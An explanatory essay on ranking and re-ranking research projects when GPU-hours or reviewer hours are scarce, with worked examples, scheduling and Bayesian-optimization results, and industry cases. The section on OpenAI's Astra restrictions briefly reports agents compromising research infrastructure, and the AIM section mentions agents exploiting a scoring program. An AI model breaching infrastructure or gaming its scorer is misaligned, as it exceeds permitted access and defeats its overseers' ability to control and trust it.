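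Suppose project X loses 3 points each week until it finishes and needs the whole cluster for six weeks. Project Y loses 2 points a week and needs the cluster for two weeks. Dividing the weekly loss by the weeks of cluster time gives X a score of 0.5 and Y a score of 1, so Y goes first. Y then finishes after two weeks and loses 4 points, and X finishes after eight weeks and loses 24, for a total of 28. If X goes first, X loses 18 points and Y loses 16, for a total of 34.

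The 6-point gap comes from waiting. Running Y first delays X by two weeks and loses 6 points, while running X first delays Y by six weeks and loses 12. Any queue that breaks Smith's order has at least one pair of adjacent projects out of order, and swapping them lowers the total loss.

Giving each project half the cluster is a tempting compromise, but it costs 32 points. Y finishes after four weeks instead of two, and X still finishes after eight. (Sharing makes more sense if a project can't use the whole cluster efficiently.)

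If every project loses the same percentage of its value when delayed by a week, Smith's rule gives the same order as value per GPU-hour. The organization with 10,000 GPU-hours would run D, B, C and then A. When projects are waiting for reviewers instead of GPUs, the ranking uses value per reviewer hour, and the order changes.

### Deadlines and informative results

Smith's rule assumes that a project loses the same amount of value for every week it is delayed. A deadline breaks this assumption, because the project keeps its full value until the date passes and may then lose all of it.

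Suppose A's results matter only if they arrive before a model release at the end of week 9. With 10,000 GPU-hours spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, the organization has about 770 a week. In the order D, B, C, A, project A finishes in the middle of week 13, too late to earn its 60 points. If A runs before C, A finishes after 8.6 weeks, and C finishes in week 13 instead of week 5. The swap is worthwhile even if the delay makes C's results useless, because that loses 45 points instead of 60.

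However, A would miss the release if it needed just 6% more GPU-hours than estimated. If A also ran before D and B, it could overrun by about 15% and still make the release.

A project can also deserve an early place if its result could change the rest of the queue. Suppose B, the replication project, has a 15% chance of refuting a published result that A relies on, which would make A pointless. Running B first saves A's 6,000 GPU-hours in 15% of cases, or 900 on average, while B needs only 500. If the two projects run at the same time, the organization may learn of the problem after it has used most of A's hours.

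Real laboratories seem to benefit from this kind of learning. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate resources, estimates that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. The estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model of how the labs made decisions.

### What a pilot does to the ratio

A pilot is often the least resource-intensive way to learn whether a project should keep its place in the queue. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success, is worth 100 points if it succeeds, and needs 3,000 GPU-hours. Its expected value is 20 points, or 6.7 per thousand GPU-hours.

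Now suppose a 200-hour pilot passes every project that would succeed and rejects 70% of those that would fail. The full project goes ahead in the 20% of cases where it would succeed and in another 24% where it would fail (30% of the remaining 80%). The pilot and full project together have an expected use of 200 + 0.44 × 3,000, or 1,520 GPU-hours. The expected value is still 20 points, so the ratio rises to 13.2 points per 1,000 GPU-hours.

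The table compares this pilot with two worse ones.

| Pilot | Expected GPU-hours | Expected value | Value per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Keeps every success, removes 70% of failures | 1,520 | 20 | 13.2 |
| Keeps half of the successes, removes 70% of failures | 1,220 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Keeps every success, removes 5% of failures | 3,080 | 20 | 6.5 |

If the organization could otherwise spend the hours on A, which yields 10 points per thousand hours, only the good pilot makes the project worth starting. Once the project passes that pilot, its chance of success is 45% and the 200 hours are already spent, so it scores 15.2 and moves just ahead of C.

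Pilots add little when success is already likely. If the project had a 90% chance of success, the same pilot would save 210 GPU-hours on average and use 200. Pilots also take reviewer time. If judging the pilot takes 4 reviewer hours and judging the full project takes 20, the pilot cuts the expected total from 20 to 12.8. But if the full project needs only 5 reviewer hours, the pilot raises the expected total from 5 to 6.2.

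The hardest quantity to estimate is the share of projects that would have succeeded but were rejected after a pilot, because nobody runs the rejected projects. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up promising ideas after small experiments. To estimate this share, an organization could occasionally run a rejected project, preferably one as small as the experiments in Kanke's study.

Some pilots test only whether the code works. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research agents in which the evaluation programs have to pass short tests before the agents begin their experiments. When the experiments run in isolated containers, the starting program also has to complete one full-length run. These checks catch broken setups and impossible workloads, but a bad idea with working code would pass.

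### Looking for failure first

The same reasoning applies to the steps within a project. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, considers projects in which every step must succeed. Many people start with the easy steps, and that work is wasted if a hard step later proves impossible. Steinhardt recommends starting with the steps that are most informative per unit of time.

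In one of his examples, an easy step takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard step takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The easy step should go first, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and the researcher can skip the four-hour step, which saves 24 minutes on average. If the hard step goes first, there is a 60% chance of skipping the 30-minute step, which saves only 18 minutes on average.

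That calculation assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a step. If it can show up at any moment, Steinhardt instead compares failure rates:

Failure rate = ln(1 / chance of success) / time needed

The hard step has a slightly higher rate than the easy step (0.23 per hour compared with 0.21), so it should go first.

Steinhardt thought the first method would require checking every possible order when there are more than two steps. But the swap argument behind Smith's rule shows that if the steps are independent, the researcher can instead sort them by chance of failure divided by time. When GPUs are scarce, the researcher divides by GPU-hours rather than time.

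On this measure, the 200-hour pilot is a very good first step. It reveals a failure 56% of the time, or 2.8 failures per thousand GPU-hours. The full project fails 80% of the time but takes 3,000 GPU-hours, which works out to 0.27 failures per thousand.

More broadly, Steinhardt recommends doing a low-effort test of every risky part before completing any of them. A researcher who needs a large dataset can first download a few thousand examples and look at them. A researcher building a system with three parts can fake one of them, for instance by letting it see the test answers, to find out how well the whole system could perform at best.

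Steinhardt reports making little progress for more than a year before working this way, and then finishing a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes contributed, and one researcher's experience is weak evidence of how much others would gain. The reasoning behind the method doesn't depend on his experience, but the probabilities it uses are rough guesses, and Steinhardt himself sorts them into broad groups.

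He also warns against concluding too much from one failed experiment, which may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. A failed attempt is a much better reason to drop an approach if the researcher can explain why other versions would fail too.

### Stopping a project that has started

The decision to continue a project should depend on the value still to come and the hours still needed. Suppose C has used 2,000 of its 3,000 GPU-hours, and disappointing early results have cut its expected value from 45 points to 20. Spending the remaining 1,000 hours on C would yield 20 points, twice as much as spending them on A. C should continue, even though 20 points would not have justified starting a 3,000-hour project.

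If C's expected value had fallen to 8 points, the organization should switch to A. It should also switch if C could still yield 45 points but now needed another 5,000 hours, because C's ratio would be 9 points per 1,000 hours. Teams that say they are nearly finished have a reason to underestimate the remaining hours, so someone outside the team might make that estimate.

When there are many versions of one project, successive halving is a simple stopping rule. Suppose E's agents have 16 candidate training methods and 3,200 GPU-hours. They train a model with each method for 50 GPU-hours and keep the best eight. Those eight get another 100 hours each, the best four get another 200, and the best two get another 400. Each round uses 800 hours. The two finalists end up with 750 hours each, compared with 200 if all 16 methods had split the budget equally.

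Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied this method to tuning machine-learning models in 2016. It requires a common score and early results that predict later ones. The optimizer task in *ComputeWise* is close to ideal, because eight of the nine candidates had clearly failed within half an hour. A candidate that starts slowly would be dropped in the first round, even if it would have won in the end. The method can't help choose between an interpretability project and a threat-model paper, since they have no common score.

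### When only the best result counts

Value per unit can give the wrong order when projects are alternative solutions to the same problem. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product and can use only one of two new technologies, alpha and omega. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

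Alpha looks better. Its expected saving is 77.5 against omega's 48, and its saving per unit of cost is 5.2 against 2.4. But the company should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need alpha and keeps the 15 it would have cost. Ignoring interest, starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha is worth 75. (With Weitzman's interest rate and development times, the values are 56.3 and 55.9.)

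Weitzman's general solution gives each option a reservation price, which is the fallback value that would make the company indifferent between trying the option and stopping. For omega, the reservation price *z* satisfies:

0.2 × (240 − *z*) = 20

So *z* is 140. The same calculation for alpha gives 70. The company tries the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when its best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every option it hasn't tried.

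The order depends on how scarce the resource is. If both costs doubled, alpha's reservation price would be 47.5 and omega's 40, so alpha would go first. The company would then stop, since even alpha's worse outcome is above 40. Ranking by value per unit of cost would miss this change, because doubling every cost halves every ratio and leaves that ranking the same.

If every option offers the same prize, Weitzman's rule reduces to first trying the option with the highest chance of success per unit of resource used. This ratio therefore gives the right order for trying possible fixes to a single fault when any working fix will do.

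Weitzman calls many of his assumptions unrealistic. He assumes that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, that the company tries them one at a time and can't abandon one halfway, and that no new options appear. The rule also requires costs and rewards to be in the same unit, so a research organization would have to multiply GPU-hours by their shadow price.

### Bayesian optimization

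Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a model and each trial uses a lot of resources. In Bayesian optimization, they use a statistical model to predict the result of each untried setting, with its uncertainty, and choose the next trial based on those predictions. A common criterion is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. When some trials use more resources than others, many people divide expected improvement by the resources each trial would use.

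*Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, by Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, proves that this ratio can perform arbitrarily badly. In a version of their example, the budget is 101 GPU-hours and the current best result is zero. Each of 101 small experiments takes one hour, and their results vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One large experiment takes all 101 hours, and its result has a standard deviation of 100.

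Each small experiment has an expected improvement of 0.40 per hour, and the large one has 0.395. The engineer therefore starts with a small experiment, which leaves too few hours for the large one. After all 101 small experiments, the best result averages about 2.5, whereas the large experiment would have averaged 40.

This resembles the knapsack example in which a tiny project crowds out a large one, but here running many small experiments doesn't make up for losing the large one. Their improvements would also be worth about 40 if they could be added together, but only the best one counts, so nearly all of that value is lost.

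Ignoring costs can be just as bad. Astudillo and colleagues prove this by making the small experiments almost as variable as the large one. If each small experiment had a standard deviation of 99, the best result from them would average about 250, but an engineer who ignored costs would still choose the large experiment.

In practice the ratio has a mixed record. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports that it did worse than plain expected improvement on nine of twenty tuning problems. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024), Xie, Astudillo and colleagues say the ratio works well on many practical problems, but they propose using Weitzman's reservation prices instead, updated after every trial. Their method matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty, and did about as well as the others on very easy and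 very hard ones.

A follow-up paper, *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025), adds a rule to stop when no remaining trial's expected improvement is worth the resources it would use. Suppose another attempt in project E takes 60 GPU-hours and has a 10% chance of improving the best fix by 5 points. The expected gain is 0.5 points. If other projects could gain 10 points per thousand GPU-hours, the same 60 hours could gain 0.6 points there, so E should stop.

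Xie and colleagues prove that, on average and after subtracting costs, a search with this rule does at least as well as one that stops after its first trial. In their experiments, many other combinations of search and stopping rules did worse than stopping after the first trial. The proof assumes that the statistical model is right. If the model underestimates how much the untried options vary, the search would end too early.

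### Projects of uncertain size

When GPU estimates are uncertain, the last project in the queue has the greatest risk of running out of hours. Suppose the organization has 7,000 GPU-hours and is considering only A and E. A needs 6,000 hours, and E needs either 1,000 or 7,000 with equal probability. If E goes first and needs 7,000, nothing is left for A, so the expected total for this order is 60 points. If A goes first, E still has an even chance of finishing in the last 1,000 hours, and the expected total is 75.

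*Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) studies the general case. Each project has a known value and an uncertain size, which the planner learns only by running it. The best plan may change after every project and can be impractical to write down. The paper shows that a simple order fixed in advance can always achieve at least a quarter of that plan's expected value. This is a weak guarantee, and a planner who updates the order as hours run out will often do much better.

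The basic version assumes that project sizes are independent and have known probabilities, and that a project that exceeds the budget earns nothing. *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to projects that also cost something to run. For research, the least realistic assumption in the basic version is that the planner can't stop a project once it has started.

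### Proposals that keep arriving

Agents can write proposals all quarter, so the organization often has to accept or reject one without knowing what will come next. If it accepts everything above a low bar, it may spend the budget before a much better proposal arrives.

One answer is to raise the bar as the budget fills. In 2008, Yunhong Zhou, Deeparnab Chakrabarty and Rajan Lukose derived a formula for this. If every proposal's ratio is between *L* and *U*, and *z* is the share of the budget already committed, the threshold is:

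Threshold = (*L*/*e*) × (*U* × *e*/*L*)^*z*

Here *e* is about 2.718. Suppose ratios range from 5 to 50 points per thousand GPU-hours. The organization accepts every proposal until it has committed 30% of the budget. The threshold then rises to 9.6 when half the budget is committed, 22 at three-quarters and 36 at 90%. If each proposal is small compared with the budget, this rule achieves at least 30% of the value of the best choice in hindsight, whatever proposals arrive and in whatever order.

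The rule protects against the worst possible sequence of proposals, so it is probably too cautious for an organization that knows roughly what proposals to expect. It also doesn't account for the time left in the quarter, although GPU-hours left over at the end may be worthless.

The minimum value for accepting a proposal should rise as the budget shrinks and fall as the quarter ends. Suppose the organization has 1,000 GPU-hours left, every proposal needs all of them, and each is equally likely to be worth 8 or 20 points. If two more proposals will arrive, the threshold is 17 points, because the organization can take the next one if it is worth 20 and otherwise wait for the last, which is worth 14 on average. If only one more will arrive, the threshold is 14. If none will arrive, the organization should accept any proposal with a positive value.

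### AIM

Some research agents already manage a queue of ideas. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds. A language model groups the ideas into clusters, ranks the clusters, and then ranks the untried ideas within each. It sends some agents to the top-ranked ideas and others to less explored ones. Each agent codes, tests and refines its idea.

An auditing step discards solutions that are trivial or exploit the scoring program. If an agent implemented a different idea from the one it received, the system records the score under the idea it tested. A planning step then decides how many agents to run in the next round. The total budget is fixed, so larger rounds leave fewer chances to learn between rounds. With 300 experiment runs and 25 agents, each agent gets 12 runs.

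Choi and colleagues tested AIM on ten automatically scored tasks, running each three times and using the same language model for every system. On five tasks about making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0%, against 65.4% for the strongest baseline. On five longer tasks in model development and GPU programming, it averaged 55.8% against 50.9%.

About two-thirds of that 4.9-point gain comes from one task, selecting training data, where AIM scored 61.8 and the strongest overall baseline scored 45.1. The average gain on the other four long tasks was about 2 points. Another system, AdaEvolve, scored 82.7 on the data task by repeatedly refining its best solution, which suggests that exploring many ideas isn't always the best use of a budget.

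AIM reached the strongest baseline's best score up to 3.1 times faster in elapsed time, but it tended to need more experiment runs than the other systems to reach its own best score. An organization short of GPU-hours should therefore compare scores after equal GPU use before concluding that AIM saves GPU-hours.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in turn on one task, speeding up a calculation called attention.

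| Version of AIM | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 90.5 |
| Without clustering | 89.0 |
| Without ranking | 87.9 |
| Without clustering or ranking | 85.9 |
| Without auditing | 87.6 |
| With a fixed number of agents per round | 88.1 |

Removing the ranking lowered performance by 2.6 points, about as much as removing the audit (2.9) or the flexible schedule (2.4). With three runs per version, the differences between these drops are too small to show which part matters most. These results come from the program-speed task on which AIM had its largest lead over the strongest baseline, so the parts may matter less on other tasks.

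The cluster rankings correlated fairly well with later results, averaging about 0.71 across the five program-speed tasks. AIM's model had an easier job than the models tested on TASTE, most of which performed near chance. It could see how other ideas in the same cluster had scored, while the TASTE models had only the text of two proposals. Its rankings generally improved after the first few rounds. An organization may therefore gain more from re-ranking its queue as results arrive than from a longer debate before the first experiment.

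Choi and colleagues also calculate how many directions an organization must try if it can't tell in advance which are good. If one in twenty is competitive, it needs to try about 14 for an even chance of finding one and about 46 for a 90% chance. At 200 GPU-hours per pilot, 46 pilots would use 9,200 of the organization's 10,000 GPU-hours. If ranking the directions first doubled the share of competitive ones among those the organization tries, it would need about half as many pilots and save about 4,600 GPU-hours.

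## Re-ranking when the scarcest resource changes

A queue may need re-ranking when new results arrive or when a different resource becomes the scarcest. A change in the scarcest resource can reverse the order even if every estimate is still right.

Suppose the example organization plans a quarter with 10,000 GPU-hours and 120 reviewer hours. GPU-hours are the scarcest resource, so it ranks proposals by value per GPU-hour and funds D, B, C and A. Before the work starts, a new cluster raises GPU-hours to 25,000, and two departures cut reviewer hours to 70.

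| Queue | Projects funded | GPU-hours used | Reviewer hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, by GPU-hour | D, B, C, A | 9,600 | 115 | 149 |
| After the change, same order | D, B | 600 | 65 | 44 |
| After the change, by reviewer hour | E, F, A, C | 21,000 | 68 | 183 |

If the organization keeps the old order, D and B take 65 of the 70 reviewer hours and no other project fits. If it switches to the reviewer-hour order, it funds the other four projects instead. The change in budgets therefore means that the organization loses 105 points if it keeps the old order and gains 34 if it switches.

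The new cluster would have required a new ranking even if nobody had left. All six projects would fit within 25,000 GPU-hours but not within 120 reviewer hours, so reviewer time would become the scarcest resource. The old ranking would still fund D, B, C and A for 149 points, and the added GPU-hours would go unused. The best set includes every project except B and is worth 207 points.

### Swap thresholds

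In less extreme cases both resources are scarce, and the order depends on how many GPU-hours one reviewer hour is worth. Call this exchange rate *t*. It is the shadow price of a reviewer hour divided by the shadow price of a GPU-hour. A project with value *v* that needs *g* GPU-hours and *h* reviewer hours then scores:

*v* / (*g* + *t* × *h*)

B is worth 20 points and needs 500 GPU-hours and 25 reviewer hours. E is worth 30 and needs 4,000 and 6. B ranks above E as long as

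20 / (500 + 25*t*) > 30 / (4,000 + 6*t*)

Multiplying out gives 80,000 + 120*t* > 15,000 + 750*t*, which holds when *t* is less than 65,000/630, or about 103. B ranks first when a reviewer hour is worth less than about 103 GPU-hours, and E ranks first when it is worth more.

For any two projects, where the first is better per GPU-hour and the second is better per reviewer hour, they swap at:

*t* = (*v*₁*g*₂ − *v*₂*g*₁) / (*v*₂*h*₁ − *v*₁*h*₂)

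Fourteen of the fifteen possible pairs on the list swap once as *t* rises. D and B are the first to swap, at 50, and A and F are the last, at 800. E and F never do, because E is better on both measures. Here is the order at several exchange rates:

| GPU-hours that one reviewer hour is worth | Order |
|---|---|
| 0 | D, B, C, A, E, F |
| 75 | C, B, A, D, E, F |
| 95 | C, A, B, E, D, F |
| 110 | A, C, E, B, D, F |
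| 200 | A, E, C, F, B, D |
| More than 800 | E, F, A, C, B, D |

The organization can calculate all of this in a spreadsheet on the day it approves the list, using only the estimates it already has. When the budgets change, someone enters the new ones, solves for the shadow prices and reads off the new order, without any reviewer having to look at a proposal again.

This matters more for longer lists. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said he and a colleague rank about 300 projects every one to two months. At ten minutes per project, the time each TASTE researcher spent, reading 300 proposals would take one person 50 hours.

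With a few large projects, it is safer to prepare whole sets than a single order. For 10,000 GPU-hours, the best sets are:

| Reviewer hours available | Best set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 115 or more | A, B, C, D | 149 |
| 90 to 114 | A, C, D | 129 |
| 75 to 89 | A, B, C | 125 |
| 50 to 74 | A, C | 105 |
| 26 to 49 | A, E | 90 |

A is in every row. If the organization suspects that it will lose reviewers, it can start A first, because it would still choose A after any loss in this range.

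The thresholds are no more exact than the estimates behind them. If E were worth 36 points instead of 30, it would overtake B at about 79 GPU-hours per reviewer hour instead of 103.

### Work under way

When the scarcest resource changes in the middle of the quarter, the organization has to decide what to do with projects that have already started. As with any decision to stop a project, only the remaining value and the remaining resource use count, but the organization now has to measure that use in the newly scarce resource.

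Suppose the organization is partway through D, B and C when the change comes, and the 25,000 GPU-hours and 70 reviewer hours are what it has left. D's reviewers have nearly finished. B has just begun. C has used 2,500 of its 3,000 GPU-hours, but its reviewers have spent only 4 of their 30 hours.

| Project | Value to come | Reviewer hours left | Value per remaining reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|
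| E (not started) | 30 | 6 | 5.0 |
| D (nearly reviewed) | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| F (not started) | 48 | 12 | 4.0 |
| A (not started) | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| C (most runs finished) | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |
| B (just started) | 20 | 22 | 0.9 |

D had the lowest value per reviewer hour at the start of the quarter and now has the second highest, so the organization should finish it. E, D, F, A and C together need 69 reviewer hours, and B has to wait. C's cluster work is almost done, but it still needs most of its reviewer hours. If the organization lost another ten reviewer hours, it would pause C next.

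The value to come excludes anything the organization has already gained. If C's early runs had already persuaded a developer not to rely on the weaker judge, and that was worth 30 of the 45 points, C would score only 0.6. The organization should then pause C and continue B.

Switching also uses some of the scarce resource. Somebody has to write down where the old project stands, and a reviewer has to learn the new one. If the organization has *H* hours left to spend and switching takes *s* of them, it should switch only if:

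New ratio > old ratio × *H* / (*H* − *s*)

If 20 hours are left and switching projects takes 4 of them, the new project has to be 25% better per hour to justify the switch. With 8 hours left, it has to be twice as good. With 4 hours left, no project is good enough, so it is usually better to finish work that is nearly done.

### Why not re-rank every week?

Suppose a reviewer hour is worth 95 GPU-hours one week and 110 the next, so that B and E swap places each time the rate changes. At 95, B is only 6% better than E, and at 110, E is less than 5% better than B, so switching is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a twentieth of the remaining hours. Two projects always score about the same near the rate at which they swap places, so having them in the wrong order there loses little value, but switching still takes the full number of hours.

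A simple remedy is for the organization to leave a gap between the rates at which it switches projects. It might move E ahead of B only when the rate rises above 130, and move B back only when the rate falls below 80. At either point the better project leads by at least 17%, enough to make up for the time lost in a switch that takes up to about 15% of the remaining hours.

A paused project takes time to restart, and the people working on it may abandon it before then. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, says in The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that Google paused some research projects for about a quarter in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work. A project's ratio doesn't include the risk that the only person who understands it will give up.

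OpenAI seems to re-rank at set times. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen said that the high-level roadmap should stay stable, and that compute allocation is one of the points when the company reconsiders the order of projects and the resources for each. OpenAI gives large blocks of compute to a few big bets in each research group, and gives managers smaller pools that they can reallocate freely. These pools can absorb small fluctuations without a re-ranking of the main list. Chen is an executive describing his own system, though, and he doesn't compare it with any other.

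### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to suspend some of its research at short notice. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI required it to run in more secure research environments.

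OpenAI reports that in the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work's share of the GPUs in the analyzed workloads fell from about a quarter before August 7 to about a tenth a week later, while the total number of GPUs shrank by about 2%.

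This is good evidence that compute moves quickly to other uses. But some of the rise in non-Astra work might have happened anyway, because teams were still adapting to the July restrictions. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution", and adds that colleagues described finding other uses for the compute.

The figures don't show whether those other uses were the most valuable available. Researchers may have moved the GPUs to the next-best projects, or to whatever they could start soonest. In the invented example, an organization that lost access to A's model could use the freed 6,000 GPU-hours for E, worth 30 points, or to repeat runs it didn't need, and the allocation chart would look the same.

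In August, space in secure environments was scarce, as were GPUs. Each Astra project needed a place in one of these environments, and moving it there took engineers a lot of work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company had reviewed its workloads one by one after the July incident to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet been moved. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first and holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations.

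Putting safety work first makes sense if that work is worth more per engineering hour than the other work, or if the organization needs its results before resuming the rest. In the second case, it should bundle the safety experiments with the work that depends on them.

The new rules also changed how many GPU-hours a project needs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If this applied to all of proposal E's 4,000 GPU-hours, E would need 4,800. Its ratio would then fall from 7.5 points per thousand GPU-hours to 6.25, just above F's 6. A new restriction therefore calls for new estimates of resource use as well as a new budget.

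### Google's researchers and its customers

Google supplies the AI chips it designs, called TPUs, to Anthropic and Meta, so its own researchers compete with those companies for them. The Star reports that current and former employees say computing power goes mostly to high-priority work such as improving Gemini, Google's main model. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, concluded that he couldn't get enough compute at Google, and left to found a company. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its most important priorities.

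Most of the named critics left to start their own companies, so they have reason to describe the old arrangement unfavorably. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also says the company is short of compute in the near term.

Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that merged in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to buy chips at prices that changed with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. A system like this keeps re-ranking work without a central list. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai says the pool shrinks when the company is training large models.

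GPU-hours also have a market price. In March 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. At that price, an organization that could rent out its own hours would give up $14,100 in rental income to run proposal A.

The organization could also use the market to relieve a shortage of reviewers. In the earlier case with 70 reviewer hours, funding A and C left 1,000 GPU-hours unused and B five reviewer hours short. If a qualified reviewer charged $150 an hour, five hours would cost $750, the price of about 320 GPU-hours. The organization could rent out those GPU-hours, hire the reviewer and fund B, gaining another 20 points. In practice, finding a customer for the GPUs would be much easier than finding a qualified reviewer who was free that month.

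### Redesigning projects

An organization can often gain more by changing a project to use less of whatever has become scarce than by re-ranking the projects as they are.

With the changed budgets of 25,000 GPU-hours and 70 reviewer hours, ranking by value per reviewer hour leaves 4,000 GPU-hours unused. Suppose C's team used 3,000 of them for repeat runs and automatic checks, and this cut C's reviewing from 30 hours to 17, mainly by catching unusable results before a reviewer saw them. Suppose also that D's proposer split the argument into separately checkable claims, which cut D's reviewing from 40 hours to 15, as in the earlier example. E, F, A, C and D would then need exactly 70 reviewer hours, for a total value of 207 points instead of 183.

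Neither change would help alone. If only C were redesigned, the organization would have 15 reviewer hours left and nothing to use them on. Redesigning only D still wouldn't make it fit beside the other four. Managers who judge each redesign separately would therefore reject both.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a research agent changes its proposals when its budget changes. The agent wrote one proposal for each of three topics at each of three budgets. The smallest budget was 20 GPU-hours, $20 for calls to commercial models, two weeks, and 8 hours of human annotation. The middle one was 200 GPU-hours, $200, eight weeks, and 40 annotation hours, and the largest was 2,000 GPU-hours, $2,000, 16 weeks, and 80 annotation hours. All nine proposals stayed within their budgets.

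For robot control, the agent proposed a simulated tabletop experiment when it had the smallest budget, and a simulation plus 240 trials on a real robot when it had the largest. For interpretability, it first proposed studying a model with existing tools and no new training. With more compute, it proposed training new tools for a model with 2 billion parameters, and then tracing step-by-step reasoning in models with 8 and 9 billion.

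On the third topic, how models use software tools, the agent stayed with one security problem and the same public benchmarks, and spent the extra budget on more tests. At the largest budget, it asked for only 740 of the 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,400 for robot control and 1,850 for interpretability. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a bigger budget changes the experiment only when compute is what limits it.

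The study is small, with one proposal for each combination. When the researchers ran the agent again on the tool-use topic with the same 200 GPU-hours, it proposed a different project, so some of the differences between budgets may be chance. All the limits rose together, so the longer schedule or extra annotation may have mattered as much as the GPUs. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the ambitious versions would have been worth more.

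The organization could ask every proposer for two or three versions at different budgets, then rank the versions and fund at most one of each project. If a proposer can't think of a use for ten times the compute, that project shouldn't receive more compute when a new cluster opens.

A redesigned project needs new estimates, and the organization should estimate its value from scratch, since the small version of an experiment may answer a different question. At Google, Dai says, researchers who want more compute often focus on short-term questions that might yield something for the next version of Gemini, because that persuades leaders. Redesigning a project this way makes it more likely to get chips, but may remove its most valuable part.

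### Preparing for the next shortage

An organization that expects a shortage can use what is plentiful now to save what will be scarce later. For example, building automatic tests takes GPU time now but can save reviewer hours on several later projects.

In the original queue, running D, B, C and A leaves 400 GPU-hours and 5 reviewer hours unused. The organization could use the GPU-hours to start E's search, which would add about 5.6 points, or it could use the GPU-hours and reviewer hours to build and check tests. Suppose next quarter brings similar proposals, 25,000 GPU-hours and only 70 reviewer hours. If the tests saved 23 reviewer hours on E, F, A and C, enough reviewer hours would be left for B, which is worth 20 points.

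Building the tests gives up 5.6 points now for a chance at 20 later, so it is worth doing if there is more than a 28% chance that the shortage arrives and the tests work. If the tests saved only 15 reviewer hours, they would add nothing next quarter, because no other project would fit.

That chance is hard to judge. Reviewers may not leave, or better models may take over some of the checking and make the tests unnecessary. Forecasts can also fail quickly, as they did for GPU prices. The one-year rental price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people had expected it to keep falling, and on-demand capacity sold out. An organization that put off proposal A in October to wait for cheaper GPUs would have paid $14,100 for its 6,000 hours in March instead of $10,200.

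SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand, including demand for Anthropic's models and open models. A research manager could have foreseen the rise only by predicting other companies' sales.

Some preparations are easier to undo than others. According to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, Google sold enormous amounts of compute on long contracts and has no prospect of returning it to its own researchers, while Meta and SpaceX rented out spare capacity but kept the option to take it back. A source cited in The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* says Google allocates capacity years ahead, although priorities can still shift with little notice.

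An organization can roughly estimate the value of keeping that option. Suppose it has 4,000 GPU-hours it doesn't need yet. If it rents them out permanently, the money will fund other work worth 20 points. If it keeps the right to take them back, customers will pay less, and the money will fund work worth 18 points. If it later needs the hours for E, it can take them back and gain 30 points instead of 18. With a 30% chance of needing them, the second contract is worth 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 30, or 21.6 points, against 20 for the first. The second contract is better as long as the chance is above one in six.

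## Large projects and strategic proposals

Observatories have rationed telescope time for decades, and the records of the Hubble Space Telescope show how ranking can affect large projects. Astronomers apply for time on Hubble in rounds called cycles. They request it in orbits, each one trip of the telescope around the Earth, and committees of other astronomers rank the proposals.

In Cycles 1 to 8, specialist panels ranked all the proposals in their field together, whatever their size. The committees chose only five programs of more than 100 orbits, which together used 990 orbits, or 4.4% of the time open to general applicants. Reid (2015), in *Time Allocation Strategies*, concludes that committees left to themselves tend to favor programs that use fewer resources. Reid works at the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the selection and gave large programs their own share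 of the time from Cycle 9.

### A quarter of the budget

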